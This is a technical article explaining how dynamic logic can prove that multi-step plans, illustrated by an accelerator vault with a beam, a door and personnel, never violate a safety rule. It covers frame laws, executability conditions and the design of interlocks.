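# Proving with modal logic that a multi-step plan never breaks a safety rule

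## Plans as programs, and what a safety proof says about them

Dynamic logic is a branch of modal logic for reasoning about what holds after an action or a series of actions. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s to prove programs correct, but it also applies to actions outside a computer. *The Gamut of Dynamic Logics* lists the actions of a moving robot alongside changes in a machine's memory. A plan for a robot or a maintenance crew is structured like a program, with some steps in a fixed order, some that depend on a condition, and some that repeat until a condition is met. So one can write the plan in dynamic logic's notation, state a safety rule as a formula, and try to prove that no execution of the plan breaks the rule.

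Modal logic adds two operators to ordinary logic, one for "necessarily" and one for "possibly". Dynamic logic has such a pair for each plan, meaning "after every execution of this plan" and "after some execution of this plan". The word "every" determines most of what a safety proof establishes and most of what it leaves open.

### A vault with a beam, a door and a person

Suppose an accelerator fires its beam into a concrete vault with a single door. Three propositions describe the situation: b (the beam is on), d (the door is open) and p (a person is inside). A *state* assigns true or false to each proposition, so the vault has eight states. Three digits in the order b, d, p name a state. For example, 100 is the state with the beam on, the door shut and nobody inside.

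Exposure, written e, is shorthand for b ∧ (d ∨ p), which means that the beam is on and either the door is open or someone is in the vault. (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".) Three of the eight states count as exposure: 110, 101 and 111. The definition is cautious, since 110 counts even if nobody is near the open door.

An *action* is a single step that takes the vault from one state to another. There are six: off, on, open, close, enter and leave. In the logic, an action is a set of pairs of states, each consisting of a state before the step and a possible state after it. The action off contains the pair (100, 000). It also contains (000, 000), because pressing the switch when the beam is already off changes nothing. Off, on, open and close have eight pairs each, one for every state. Enter has only two, (010, 011) and (110, 111), because a person can enter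 only when the door is open and they are not already inside. Leave has the same two pairs reversed. In the pair (110, 111), a person walks into a live beam, which is possible because the vault has no interlock yet.

The eight states and these 36 pairs make up a *transition model*, which can be drawn as eight dots with labelled arrows between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* defines such a model in general as a non-empty set of states W, a map R that gives each action its pairs, and a map V that gives each proposition the states in which it is true. This is a Kripke model, the standard structure for modal logic, where the states are called "possible worlds". Pratt (1978), in *Applications of Modal Logic to Programming*, based a logic of action on this correspondence between possible worlds and machine states.

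A technician has to enter and leave the vault, and the beam should be running afterwards. The plan, starting from 100, is "off; open; enter; leave; close; on".

| Step | State (b, d, p) | Situation | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | beam on, door shut, vault empty | false |
| off | 000 | beam off, door shut, vault empty | false |
| open | 010 | beam off, door open, vault empty | false |
| enter | 011 | beam off, door open, technician inside | false |
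| leave | 010 | beam off, door open, vault empty | false |
| close | 000 | beam off, door shut, vault empty | false |
| on | 100 | beam on, door shut, vault empty | false |

The order of the steps matters, because swapping the first two would make the second state 110, which is exposure. The seven-line table is enough to settle whether the plan is safe only because there is one known starting state and every action has exactly one outcome.

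### Box and diamond

If the door's latch wears out, close sometimes fails to shut the door. None of the three propositions describes wear, so the model represents it by giving close two possible outcomes from 010, either 000 or 010 again. The maintenance plan then has two possible executions, one ending in 100, as before, and the other in 110, with the beam on and the door open.

If an engineer tries the plan and the latch catches, the run will be safe. That run shows that some execution ends safely, but neither it nor ten more safe runs can show that every execution does.

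Dynamic logic has separate operators for these two claims. For a plan α and a formula φ:

- the *diamond* ⟨α⟩φ is true in a state x if α can lead from x to at least one state in which φ is true;
- the *box* [α]φ is true in a state x if φ is true in every state y to which α can lead from x.

The box is the necessity operator. In ordinary modal logic, "necessarily φ" is true in a world when φ is true in all worlds accessible from it, and here "accessible" means "reachable by carrying out α". Each operator can be defined from the other with two negations, because ⟨α⟩φ means the same as ¬[α]¬φ. The safety claim [α]¬e is therefore equivalent to ¬⟨α⟩e, which means that no execution of α ends in exposure.

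For the vault with the worn latch, ⟨α⟩¬e and ⟨α⟩e are both true at 100, and [α]¬e is false. A good test run is evidence for the first formula only. A bad run proves the second and so refutes the safety claim. A test run can establish a box formula only for the state it started from, and only if the tester knows that no other executions are possible from there, as with a plan in which every step has a single outcome. Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, express the single-outcome condition as ⟨α⟩φ → [α]φ, which means that if φ holds after some execution of α, it holds after every execution.

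If α cannot be carried out in x at all, there is no state y to check, so [α]φ is true at x for any φ. For example, nobody can enter while the door is shut, so [enter]e and [enter]¬e are both true at 100. The plan "enter; on" is therefore technically safe from 100, because it gets stuck on its first step. To rule out such cases, a safety claim also needs ⟨α⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a formula that is true everywhere. ⟨α⟩⊤ is true when at least one execution of α reaches the end.

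### The grammar of plans

Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) builds every plan from single actions using four constructions. It defines each construction in terms of pairs of states, so the pairs for a long plan follow from the pairs for its parts.

- **a**, a single action. The model supplies its pairs.
- **α;β**, first α and then β. It leads from x to y if there is some state z such that α leads from x to z and β leads from z to y.
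- **α∪β**, either α or β. It leads from x to y if at least one of the two does.
- **φ?**, a test: go on if φ is true, otherwise stop. It leads from x to x itself, provided that φ is true there, and nowhere else.
- **α\***, repeat α any finite number of times, including zero. It leads from x to y if a chain of α-steps connects them.

The program α∪β runs either α or β, without specifying which. This usually suits a safety claim, because [α∪β]φ requires φ to hold after either branch, whether the crew, the software or the weather determines which one runs.

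Familiar programming commands are abbreviations. Fischer and Ladner write "if φ then α else β" as (φ?; α) ∪ (¬φ?; β), and "while φ do α" as (φ?; α)\*; ¬φ?. In the conditional, only one of the two tests can succeed in a given state, so the state determines which branch runs. In the loop, the final test blocks any execution that leaves while φ is still true.

A test is enough to repair the maintenance plan for the worn latch. Replace the last two steps by "close; if the door is open, stop here, else on", or in symbols:

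close; (d? ∪ (¬d?; on))

From 010, close leads to 000 or 010. In 000 the door is shut, so the second branch runs and the plan ends in 100. In 010 the first branch runs and the plan ends in 010, with the beam off and the door open. Neither end state involves exposure, so [α]¬e is true at 100 again. The drawbacks are that the beam may stay off and that the plan now relies on an accurate reading of the door.

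A plan that allows repetition can have more executions than anyone could test. Suppose the technician may go in and out as often as the job requires: off; open; (enter; leave)\*; close; on. There are only eight states, but the plan has an execution for every number of visits, so it has infinitely many. If the latch is sound, they all end in state 100. The single formula [α]¬e covers all of them.

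The full safety claim for the vault also has to mention where the plan starts:

(b ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬p) → [off; open; enter; leave; close; on] ¬e

The formula means that if the beam is on, the door shut and the vault empty, then every execution of the plan ends without exposure. This form, with one condition before the program and another after it, goes back to the logic of programs that C. A. R. Hoare published in 1969, where it is written as a triple {A} α {B}. The definitions above also yield equivalences such as [α;β]φ ↔ [α][β]φ, which let us break a long plan into parts in a proof. But the formula guarantees less than the table did, because it covers only the end of the plan. The plan "open; close" also satisfies it from 100, even though it passes through 110.

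### True in one vault, or in every vault that obeys the rules

Every claim so far has been about one particular model, which has only eight states and is easy to check by drawing it. How a proof differs from this check depends on how widely a formula holds. A formula may be true at just one state of one model. It is *valid in a model* if it is true at every state of that model, and *valid* if it is true at every state of every model.

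Formulas of the last kind are laws of logic and contain no information about vaults. Fischer and Ladner call them "contentless" because they do not depend on what the basic actions mean. The formula [off]¬b, "after off, the beam is off", is not valid, because the logic does not fix what off does, and in some models off switches the beam on. The safety claim for the maintenance plan is not valid either, for the same reason.

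Experts write down *domain rules* for the field of application, such as [off]¬b. A model satisfies the rules if each of them is true at each of its states. A safety proof has to show that the safety claim holds in every model that satisfies the rules. It doesn't have to cover other models, such as the one where off switches the beam on.

The latch shows why it is worth proving a plan safe from rules rather than checking it against one model. Suppose the rules for close specify that it affects neither the beam nor the person, but not whether the door ends up shut. The models with the sound latch and the worn latch both satisfy these rules, as does a model where the door never shuts. Someone who checks the original plan against only the sound-latch model will find it safe, but an attempt to prove it safe from the rules will correctly fail, because the rules allow the door to stay open. Adding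 the rule [close]¬d, which requires the door to be shut after close, excludes the other two models. The proof then succeeds, given rules that likewise pin down the other five actions, and whoever wrote the new rule is responsible for whether the actual latch satisfies it.

A proof from rules therefore covers even vaults that nobody has drawn or has enough information to draw. If no proof is found, the plan may be dangerous, or the rules may leave too much open. Examining a model that satisfies the rules but contains an exposed execution usually shows which is the case.

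A PDL formula is valid, meaning true in every model, exactly when it can be derived from a set of axioms that Krister Segerberg proposed in 1977. In 1978 Rohit Parikh published what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the first proof that these axioms are complete, meaning that every valid formula can be derived from them. The converse, that every derivable formula is valid, is easy to prove.

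### From program verification to robot planning

Several people came close to dynamic logic before it had a name. Andrzej Salwicki developed a related system, algorithmic logic, in 1970, and Rod Burstall noticed the analogy between modal logic and reasoning about programs in 1974. The version that caught on began as class notes for an introductory course at MIT. Pratt (1976), in *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic*, turned them into a theory in which a program is a set of transitions between states, and each program has its own modal operator. He did part of the work with R. Moore in 1974. According to Segerberg, Meyer and Kracht (2013), in *Notes to The Logic of Action*, Moore pointed out to him how similar program logic and modal logic are.

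Pratt's basic steps were the tests and assignments of a real programming language, such as "set x to x − 1", and his formulas could quantify over numbers. Fischer and Ladner removed both features in their propositional version, where the basic programs are labels with no built-in meaning and the formulas contain only propositions that are true or false. This is a serious loss for verifying arithmetic but close to ideal for planning, because an action like "open the door" has no built-in mathematical meaning and a rule has to supply one anyway.

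Rosenschein (1981), in *Plan Synthesis*, applied this approach to robots. Stanley Rosenschein worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, and wanted to find plans as well as check them. His paper uses "program" and "plan" interchangeably and covers sequences and conditionals but not loops. Rosenschein (1982) reprinted it in *Research on Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

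A planning problem in his sense has three parts: a vocabulary of propositions and actions, domain constraints, and requirements. Some domain constraints are plain facts about every state, and others have the form p → [a]q, meaning that action a brings about q when p holds. Requirements have the form p → [u]q, where u is a placeholder for the plan to be found. A solution is a plan that, when substituted for u, makes every requirement provable from the domain constraints. It is not enough for the requirements to be true in one model. He also assumed ⟨a⟩⊤ for every action a, so that plans could not get stuck. Under this assumption, enter would have to lead somewhere even with the door shut, perhaps back to 100.

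Rosenschein searched for a plan forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, keeping a formula that describes each state along the way. Trying every possible plan in turn and testing the resulting formula would also work in principle, but he dismissed this as hopelessly inefficient.

He used these descriptions to handle prevention. Besides the goal, the user supplies a condition m to maintain and a condition v to prevent, both ordinary formulas without boxes. If D describes a state that the plan passes through, and the domain constraints prove D → (¬m ∨ v), then the state certainly violates at least one of the conditions, and the search abandons that path.

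Suppose the vault starts in state 100, the goal p is to have a technician inside, and the forbidden condition v is e. The shortest plan is "open; enter", but after "open" the description is b ∧ d ∧ ¬p, which implies e, so the search drops that path. The plan "off; open; enter" passes the check and reaches the goal in state 011. When the start is fully described and each action has only one outcome, the check rejects unsafe plans and keeps safe ones, as a safety engineer would want.

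With the worn latch it does not. After close the description is ¬b ∧ ¬p, with nothing about the door, and after on it is b ∧ ¬p. That formula does not imply e, because the door may be shut. The check therefore keeps the path, although 110 is one of the two states that fit the description. Rosenschein's check removes plans that are provably bad. Keeping only plans that are provably safe requires a proof of D → (m ∧ ¬v) at every state along the way. The two checks agree when the description settles whether m and v hold, but can differ when it does not settle both.

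Rosenschein limited his check to situations where nobody expects to replan during execution, and he referred readers to Pratt (1978), in *Six Lectures on Dynamic Logic*, for a more thorough treatment of intermediate states. The stricter check applies the same propositional reasoning to a different formula. But it errs toward rejecting plans, so if the rules about the latch leave out too much, it will reject a maintenance plan that would have harmed no one.

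## Encoding an action as formulas

A proof from rules can use only what the rules contain, so each action must be written as a set of formulas. These formulas must cover when the action is possible, what it changes and what it leaves unchanged.

In *Metatheory of actions*, Herzig and Varzinczak (2007) sort such formulas by their shape. An *executability law*, φ → ⟨a⟩⊤, means that action a is possible in every state where φ holds. An *inexecutability law*, φ → [a]⊥, means that a is impossible wherever φ holds. Here ⊥ is a formula that is false everywhere, so it can hold after every execution of a only if a has no executions. An *effect law*, φ → [a]ψ, means that ψ holds after a if φ held before. A *frame law* has the same shape but concerns something that a does not change. For example, b → [enter]b means that if the beam was on before somebody entered, it is still on afterwards.

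These are all the formulas for two of the vault's actions:

| | open | enter |
|---|---|---|
| executability | ⟨open⟩⊤ | ⟨enter⟩⊤ ↔ (d ∧ ¬p) |
| effect | [open]d | d → [enter]p |
| frame: beam | b → [open]b | b → [enter]b |
| | ¬b → [open]¬b | ¬b → [enter]¬b |
| frame: person or door | p → [open]p | d → [enter]d |
| | ¬p → [open]¬p | ¬d → [enter]¬d |

The double arrow for enter combines an executability law and an inexecutability law in one formula. Herzig and Varzinczak prefer to keep the two laws separate, because there may be states in which nobody knows whether the action is possible, and neither law should cover those states.

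The formulas for enter recover its two pairs. In 010 the door is open and nobody is inside, so enter is possible. Afterwards p is true by the effect law, while d stays true and b stays false by the frame laws, so the only outcome is 011. The same reasoning gives 111 as the only outcome from 110. The last frame law, ¬d → [enter]¬d, is redundant because nobody can enter through a shut door.

The frame laws must be stated even when they seem obvious, because PDL does not imply that opening a door leaves a beam off. In Herzig and Varzinczak's example, an agent loads a gun, and the effect and executability laws alone do not imply in PDL that the agent still has the gun afterwards. In the vault, without ¬b → [open]¬b, we cannot prove that "off; open" ends without exposure, because a vault whose door motor restarts the beam would satisfy all the remaining rules.

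Leaving out a frame law can make it impossible to prove that a safe plan is safe, but including a false one is worse. If the door motor in the actual vault shares a circuit with the beam, ¬b → [open]¬b is false, and a valid proof that uses it can conclude that a dangerous plan is safe.

### The frame problem

Each of the vault's six actions changes one proposition and leaves two unchanged. That makes twelve statements about what does not change. Each statement takes two formulas, one for "stays true" and one for "stays false", so the vault has 24 frame laws and only six effect laws.

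In general, n propositions and m actions form n·m combinations. Most actions change very little, so nearly every combination needs a frame statement. A facility with 100 propositions and 50 actions, each of which changes two propositions, needs 4,900 frame statements. Adding one proposition to the vault, such as whether the ventilation is running, requires a new frame statement for each of the six existing actions, even though none of them affects ventilation.

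Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak (2003), in *Regression in Modal Logic*, also put the number of frame laws close to n·m, and they describe a 20-year debate over the *frame problem*, which is how to infer these laws without stating them. According to Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem in the situation calculus*, the problem surfaced in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes worked out how one might reason about starting a telephone conversation. They used the situation calculus, a form of predicate logic that treats situations and actions as objects, to write down the preconditions and effects of looking up a number and dialling it. Hayes later complained that there ought to be a concise way to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged, but there seemed to be none.

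### Encodings that avoid the list

Raymond Reiter proposed in 1991 to organise the rules by proposition. For each proposition, one formula collects the actions that can make it true or false. Demolombe and colleagues put these *successor-state axioms* into modal form. In the vault only open can open the door and only close can shut it, so for every action a:

[a]d ↔ (¬Poss(a) ∨ a = open ∨ (d ∧ a ≠ close))

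`Poss(a)` is the condition under which `a` is possible. Leaving impossible actions aside for now, the formula means that the door is open after `a` if and only if `a` is `open`, or the door was already open and `a` is not `close`.

The vault needs three such axioms, one per proposition, and six executability formulas, so the count is n + m where it used to be close to n·m. The frame laws then follow. The axiom for the beam is

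[a]b ↔ (¬Poss(a) ∨ a = on ∨ (b ∧ a ≠ off))

and with enter in place of a it shrinks to [enter]b ↔ (¬Poss(enter) ∨ b), which implies b → [enter]b.

This saving depends on the axiom for d being complete, so whoever writes it must be sure that no action except open and close ever moves the door. Reiter's basic method also requires every action to have a single outcome and no indirect effects. Its axioms quantify over actions ("for every a"), which PDL cannot do. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that successor-state axioms solve only the representational part of the frame problem. Reasoning with them is a separate difficulty, because a long proof still has to carry each unchanged fact from one state to the next.

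In 1995 De Giacomo and Lenzerini, in *PDL-based framework for reasoning about actions*, found a way to stay close to PDL. They extended it with an action "any", which stands for any single step, and with complements, so that ¬close stands for any step that does not include close. Two formulas then settle when the door stays as it is:

d → [¬close]d

¬d → [¬open]¬d

The vault needs six formulas of this kind, and the number stays at six however many actions someone adds, provided that the new ones leave b, d and p alone. The two researchers also give a version that looks backwards, in which a raised minus sign reverses an action:

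[any](d → (⟨any⁻⟩d ∨ ⟨open⁻⟩⊤))

If the door is open after a step, either it was open just before or somebody has just opened it. This version also assumes that every state has only one predecessor. The logic allows several actions in the same step. In one example, a vase slides off a table if someone lifts one side of the table, but stays put if both sides are lifted together.

A third approach, from 1999, keeps the frame laws out of the rules altogether. Castilho, Gasquet and Herzig, in *Formalizing action and change in modal logic I*, combine modal logic with a list of dependences. An entry a ⇝ L means that action a may make L true, where L is a proposition or its negation. The vault's list has six entries:

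on ⇝ b, off ⇝ ¬b, open ⇝ d, close ⇝ ¬d, enter ⇝ p, leave ⇝ ¬p

For every possible entry missing from the list, the logic includes the matching frame law as an axiom. For example, enter ⇝ ¬b is not on the list, so b → [enter]b holds. Demolombe and colleagues proved that, for actions with a single outcome, this method and Reiter's axioms have the same consequences if both start from the same information.

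Because the list records what an action may change, it can also describe the worn latch. We keep the entry close ⇝ ¬d but drop the effect law [close]¬d. Close may then shut the door or fail to, but it still cannot change the beam's state, move a person or open a door that was shut. Indirect effects are harder to handle because, as Herzig and Varzinczak concede, someone has to list these dependences too. For example, a warning lamp wired to the beam would need its own entry, on ⇝ lamp.

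### From a planning language to assignments

The frame laws are unnecessary if the basic actions are assignments. In the Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments (DL-PA), the only basic steps are p←⊤, which makes p true, and p←⊥, which makes it false. By definition, an assignment leaves every other proposition unchanged.

This is close to how automated planners already describe actions. Many of them read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which gives each action a precondition and an effect. In PDDL, enter might look like this:

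```
(:action enter
  :precondition (and (door-open) (not (person-inside)))
  :effect (person-inside))
```

Herzig, Menezes and colleagues, in *On the revision of planning tasks*, give a recipe for translating planning actions. The precondition becomes a test, each proposition that the action adds becomes an assignment to true, and each one that it deletes becomes an assignment to false. Enter adds one proposition and deletes none, so the result is short:

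(d ∧ ¬p)?; p←⊤

Leave deletes the same proposition, so it becomes (d ∧ p)?; p←⊥.

Herzig and colleagues define a planning action as applying its deletions first and its additions second, but their program runs them in the opposite order. The two versions agree only if no proposition is on both lists. For example, an action might reset the door by shutting it and opening it again, with door-open listed as both a deletion and an addition. The door ends up open under the definition, but the program d←⊤; d←⊥ leaves it shut. A plan that switches the beam on next would then be proved safe even though it would expose someone in the vault. Putting the deletions first in the program removes the discrepancy.

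Stephan and Biundo (1992), in *A New Logical Framework for Deductive Planning*, had already built actions from add and delete operations. They pointed out that an algorithm can find most frame laws just by inspecting the text of the program. For example, if colour does not appear in the program for moving a block, moving the block leaves its colour unchanged.

Writing every action as a program of assignments also fixes each action's pairs of states, so the programs describe a single vault rather than every vault that obeys the rules. Rules can leave open whether the latch works, but with assignments, an author who does not know has to write both outcomes into the program for close.

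### Impossible actions make every box formula true

The successor-state axiom for the door includes the clause ¬Poss(a), which makes [a]d true whenever a is impossible. The axiom for ¬d has the same clause. Both axioms need it because any box formula about an impossible action is vacuously true, as with "enter; on" at a shut door.

Suppose the vault gets an interlock that keeps the door from opening while the beam is on, so the formula for open becomes ⟨open⟩⊤ ↔ ¬b. Someone then writes the steps of a plan in the wrong order, "open; off; enter", and starts in state 100. The first step is impossible, so the plan has no executions. All of the following are true at 100:

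- [open; off; enter]¬e, "the plan ends without exposure";
- [open; off; enter]p, "the plan ends with the technician inside";
- [open; off; enter]¬p, "the plan ends with the vault empty".

Software that checks only box formulas would approve this plan, both as safe and as a way of getting the technician inside.

Without the interlock, [open]¬e is true only in the four states where the beam is off. With it, the formula is true in all eight, in four because opening the door is harmless and in the other four because the door does not open. This safety verdict is correct if the interlock physically keeps the door shut. If "beam off" is only an instruction in the operating manual and the door has no lock, people can open it while the beam is on. The model contains no such event, so the danger will not show up in any proof. An executability condition should therefore describe what is physically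 possible, and what people are supposed to do belongs among the rules that experts impose.

In Reiter's calculus, by contrast, every action leads to some situation, even firing a gun that nobody is holding, and a separate predicate, Poss, marks the actions that can really happen. This does not remove the problem, because Reiter's 2001 book drops the Poss clause from the successor-state axioms, and Demolombe and colleagues point out that anyone who uses that version has to put the conditions for possibility back by hand.

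The remedy is to also prove that the plan can run. De Giacomo and Lenzerini do this for the vase. They note that their box formulas don't establish whether anyone can lift the table, so they derive diamond formulas to settle the question.

Adding ⟨α⟩⊤ to the safety claim is enough only if every step has at most one outcome. Take the worn latch again, together with an interlock that blocks "on" while the door is open. From 010, ⟨close; on⟩⊤ is true because the latch may catch, but if it doesn't, the plan gets stuck. The stronger requirement is that each step is possible after every execution of the steps before it:

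⟨a₁⟩⊤ ∧ [a₁]⟨a₂⟩⊤ ∧ [a₁;a₂]⟨a₃⟩⊤ ∧ …

*KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) states the same requirement for the situation calculus. The rules must imply that each action is possible in the situation that the actions before it produce.

The plan with its steps in the right order, "off; open; enter", meets the requirement from 100, even with the interlock on the door:

1. ⟨off⟩⊤ holds in every state.
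2. [off]⟨open⟩⊤ follows from the effect law [off]¬b, since open needs only that the beam is off.
3. [off; open]⟨enter⟩⊤ needs an open door and an empty vault. The effect law [open]d provides the first. The second holds at the start, and the frame laws ¬p → [off]¬p and ¬p → [open]¬p preserve it.

Without executability laws, the effect, frame and inexecutability laws cannot prove that even the first step of a plan can be executed. Erasing every arrow from the vault's transition model would make every action impossible, but these laws would all still be true, because they are box formulas and there would be no outcomes left to check. Herzig and Varzinczak report that several authors leave executability laws out and expect the reasoning method to infer them. They argue for writing them down, since anyone with a plan that achieves a goal will also want to know that it can be executed.

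One way to avoid forgetting executability laws is to combine them with effect laws. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues did this in *Classic planning for mobile robots*, where they planned the movements of a robot named Tino with laws that correspond roughly to φ → (⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]ψ). Stating an effect this way also asserts that the action is possible, which can be false in a real corridor. Tino's software therefore set a time limit for each action, and when an action ran over, it could report a reason such as a closed door and make a new plan.

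### An off switch that may fail

An action can also be possible and still not work, as when somebody presses the off switch and the beam stays on. The encoding for this is off ∪ skip, where skip is the test ⊤?, which always succeeds and changes nothing. Each of the four states with the beam on has two outcomes, one with the beam off and one with no change. Each of the other four has one outcome, because off and skip both leave the state as it is. The combined action therefore has twelve pairs of states.

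A box formula about the combined action must hold for both branches, and [skip]φ is the same as φ, so:

[off ∪ skip]φ ↔ ([off]φ ∧ φ)

Anything certain to be true after the unreliable switch was already true before it. If φ is ¬b, the right-hand side reduces to ¬b, so the beam is sure to be off afterwards only if it was off before. The effect law no longer holds, so it cannot justify any later step that requires the beam to be off. The frame laws still hold, because neither branch changes the door or the person. The formula ⟨off ∪ skip⟩¬b also remains true everywhere, since the switch may work.

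The action enter is not executable while the door is shut, but enter ∪ skip always is, because one of its branches does nothing. A proof of ⟨enter ∪ skip⟩⊤ therefore doesn't show whether anyone can get in. If the attempt itself has a precondition, the author can put it in front as a test, as in (d ∧ ¬p)?; (enter ∪ skip).

Demolombe and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate two ways to describe an uncertain outcome. One is a choice between two actions with definite results, tossHeads ∪ tossTails. The other is to list both results as dependences and leave open when each occurs. For the switch, the first option is off ∪ skip, and the second keeps the dependence off ⇝ ¬b but deletes the law [off]¬b. Both options allow the same proofs that a plan ends without exposure, because such a proof has to cover the worst case. But only off ∪ skip lets someone prove that the beam *can* stay on, because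 the second option leaves open the possibility that the switch always works.

*Defeasible Modalities* (Britz and Varzinczak, 2013) ranks states from more to less normal and adds a weaker box that covers only the most normal outcomes of an action. Its example is a nuclear plant in which a hazard exists when the atomic pile is on and the cooling is off. In that state, flipping the pile's switch either ends the hazard or changes nothing. Ending it is the more normal outcome, so "flipping the switch normally leads to safety" is true in the model, while the ordinary box formula is false. The weaker box suits a planner that can repair failures as they occur, but it doesn't suit a safety proof, which must cover the outcome where someone flips the switch and the pile stays on.

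## Writing the domain rules

The formulas for single actions describe what each action does. Experts also write rules for the vault as a whole, and these take four logical forms.

| Kind of rule | Form | Example | Place in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| definition | new symbol ↔ formula | e ↔ (b ∧ (d ∨ p)) | premise |
| law | formula without boxes | b → m | premise |
| interlock | φ → [a]⊥ | b → [open]⊥ | premise |
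| prohibition | [α]¬φ | [α]¬e | conclusion |

A *definition* gives a name to a formula. It doesn't rule out any states, since each of the vault's eight states already determines whether e is true. The symbol e needs no frame laws of its own, and adding them can introduce errors. For example, ¬e → [open]¬e is false at 100, even though it looks like the vault's other frame laws, because e is false there and opening the door leads to 110, where e is true.

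A *law* is true in every state that can occur. Suppose a fourth proposition, m, means that the mains power is on. The beam cannot run without power, so b → m is a law, and it rules out four of the sixteen combinations of b, d, p and m. The law also limits which formulas can describe actions. If a new action, cut, switches off the mains, the routine frame law b → [cut]b would imply that a running beam stays on without power. The author has to write [cut]¬b instead.

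An *interlock* makes an action impossible in some states, so it is an inexecutability law. A *prohibition* concerns states that can occur but the plan must avoid. The proof has to derive the prohibition from the other rules.

You can't tell from the symbols alone whether a formula is a law or the condition in a prohibition, because b → m and ¬e are both ordinary formulas without boxes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the safe states of the Large Hadron Collider as a subset of its physically possible states. Laws should define the possible states, and prohibitions should narrow these to the safe ones.

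### A prohibition written as a law

"Nobody may be exposed" sounds like a rule of the vault, so an author might add ¬e to the premises. The states 110, 101 and 111 then disappear from every model. Take the vault without an interlock and the one-step plan "open" from 100, which is plainly dangerous. The premises now clash:

1. Open is possible in every state. If the beam is on, it leads to a state with the beam on and the door open, which is exposure.
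2. No exposed state exists, so no state with the beam on can exist either.
3. On is possible in every state and leads to a state with the beam on.
4. So no state can exist at all, but every model has at least one.

No model satisfies these premises, so they entail every formula. We can therefore prove that "open" is safe, that it ends in exposure, and that somebody can carry it out. Because of that last proof, the plan also passes the executability check.

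Without the executability laws, the premises do have models, built from the five remaining states. In these models nobody can open the door at 100, so [open]¬e is vacuously true. The rules now describe an interlock that the real system doesn't have. This time the executability check reveals the mistake, because ⟨open⟩⊤ is false at 100.

Two tests catch both versions of the error. The rules should have at least one model with an exposed state, and an attempt to prove that a plainly dangerous plan is safe should fail.

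Risk analysts can also exclude states that can actually occur, even without writing any formulas. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to Sakharov, the flow was well above that of the largest incident that risk analysts had earlier considered credible. A model that included that maximum flow as a law would have had no state representing the accident.

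The opposite mistake is to forget a prohibition. Groote and Volk (2025), in *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour*, specified the software for a Dutch complex of two locks and a flood barrier and checked 53 requirements against it. In an earlier project on the same complex, other engineers had generated a controller automatically from a list of rules. The list lacked the rule that the barrier must not move in emergency mode, so the controller could start the barrier's engines during an emergency. Simulation had not revealed the gap, and the engineers learned of it only when Groote and Volk pointed it out.

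Groote and Volk recommend collecting many requirements, ideally from independent teams. But experts may not have settled on a rule. When Groote and Volk asked whether the traffic lights may return to green during an emergency, the experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant.

### Rules about order

"Search the vault before switching on" is a rule about the past. A crew that has searched the vault and a crew that has not can both be in state 000, about to switch on the beam. Every formula built from b, d and p has the same value for both crews, so none of them can express the rule.

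The solution is to add a *memory proposition*, s, which means that somebody has searched the vault since the door last opened. Let search be a camera sweep of the shut vault:

- ⟨search⟩⊤ ↔ (¬d ∧ ¬p), "a search can be completed only if the door is shut and nobody is inside";
- [search]s, "after a search, the memory is set";
- [open]¬s, "opening the door clears the memory".

The other five actions leave s unchanged, and search leaves b, d and p unchanged. The rule about order is now a prohibition on states where b ∧ ¬s holds. Adding s doubles the number of states from eight to sixteen.

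The original maintenance plan, "off; open; enter; leave; close; on", breaks this rule even though it exposes nobody. Opening the door makes s false and no later step makes it true again, so the plan ends with b true and s false. If "search" is inserted between "close" and "on", the plan ends with both true.

The first formula for search is correct only if a search never misses anybody. If the camera has a blind spot, the formula should be ⟨search⟩⊤ ↔ ¬d. The plan "close; search; on" from 011 then obeys the rule about order and still ends in 101, with a person beside a live beam. So we still have to prove ¬e, even after proving that the crew always searches first.

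Accelerator designers build such memories into their equipment. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on a proposed collider at CERN, includes an empty machine and armed "search memories" among the conditions for running the beam.

Designers also have to decide which actions clear the memory. *SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2019), also from CERN, describes a dedicated access door through which people enter a surface hall "to avoid losing the patrol" (the record of the last search). In the logic, entry through that door would have the frame law s → [enter]s, while entry through another door would clear s.

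The *STAR HE-Linac Complete Detailed Design Report* (2021) describes a stricter search procedure for a linear accelerator. The searchers press a start button, then confirmation buttons along their path, and finally a completion button at the exit. The accelerator must not restart if they press the buttons in the wrong order or run out of time. One memory proposition per button can record the order if each button after the first sets its proposition only when the previous one is set. PDL has no clock, but an extra action, expire, can represent a timeout by clearing all these propositions. Putting expire ∪ skip between the steps of a plan makes the proof cover a timeout at any of those points.

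### The rules of accelerator interlocks

*Conceptual Design Report of Super Tau-Charm Facility* (Bao, Bogomyagkov and colleagues, 2025) lists three core functions for the personnel interlock of a collider planned in China: keeping people out of zones where the machine is producing radiation, preventing radiation while people are inside, and preventing uncontrolled leakage. The first two translate into b → [enter]⊥ and p → [on]⊥. Expressing the third would require propositions that the vault example doesn't have.

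Because the vault's definition of exposure also covers an open door, the vault needs three interlocks:

- p → [on]⊥
- d → [on]⊥
- b → [open]⊥

Under these rules, no single step leads from an unexposed state to an exposed one, so every plan that starts in an unexposed state is safe. It may still get stuck.

But the last of these formulas would be false at the LHC. *A Long-Baseline Atom Interferometer at CERN LHC Point 4* (2025), a study for a new experiment in one of its access shafts, describes a door with emergency handles on both sides. Turning the handle, or opening the door, makes the safety system dump the beam. The action is possible, and switching off the beam is one of its effects:

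⟨open⟩⊤ ∧ [open](d ∧ ¬b)

The author also has to delete the frame law b → [open]b. Both kinds of interlock make [open]¬e true in every state, but they lead to different results for the plan "open; enter; leave; close" from 100. An interlock that blocks the door stops the plan at its first step. One that dumps the beam lets the plan finish safely in 000, but with the beam off. Treating the opening and the dump as a single step ignores any delay between them.

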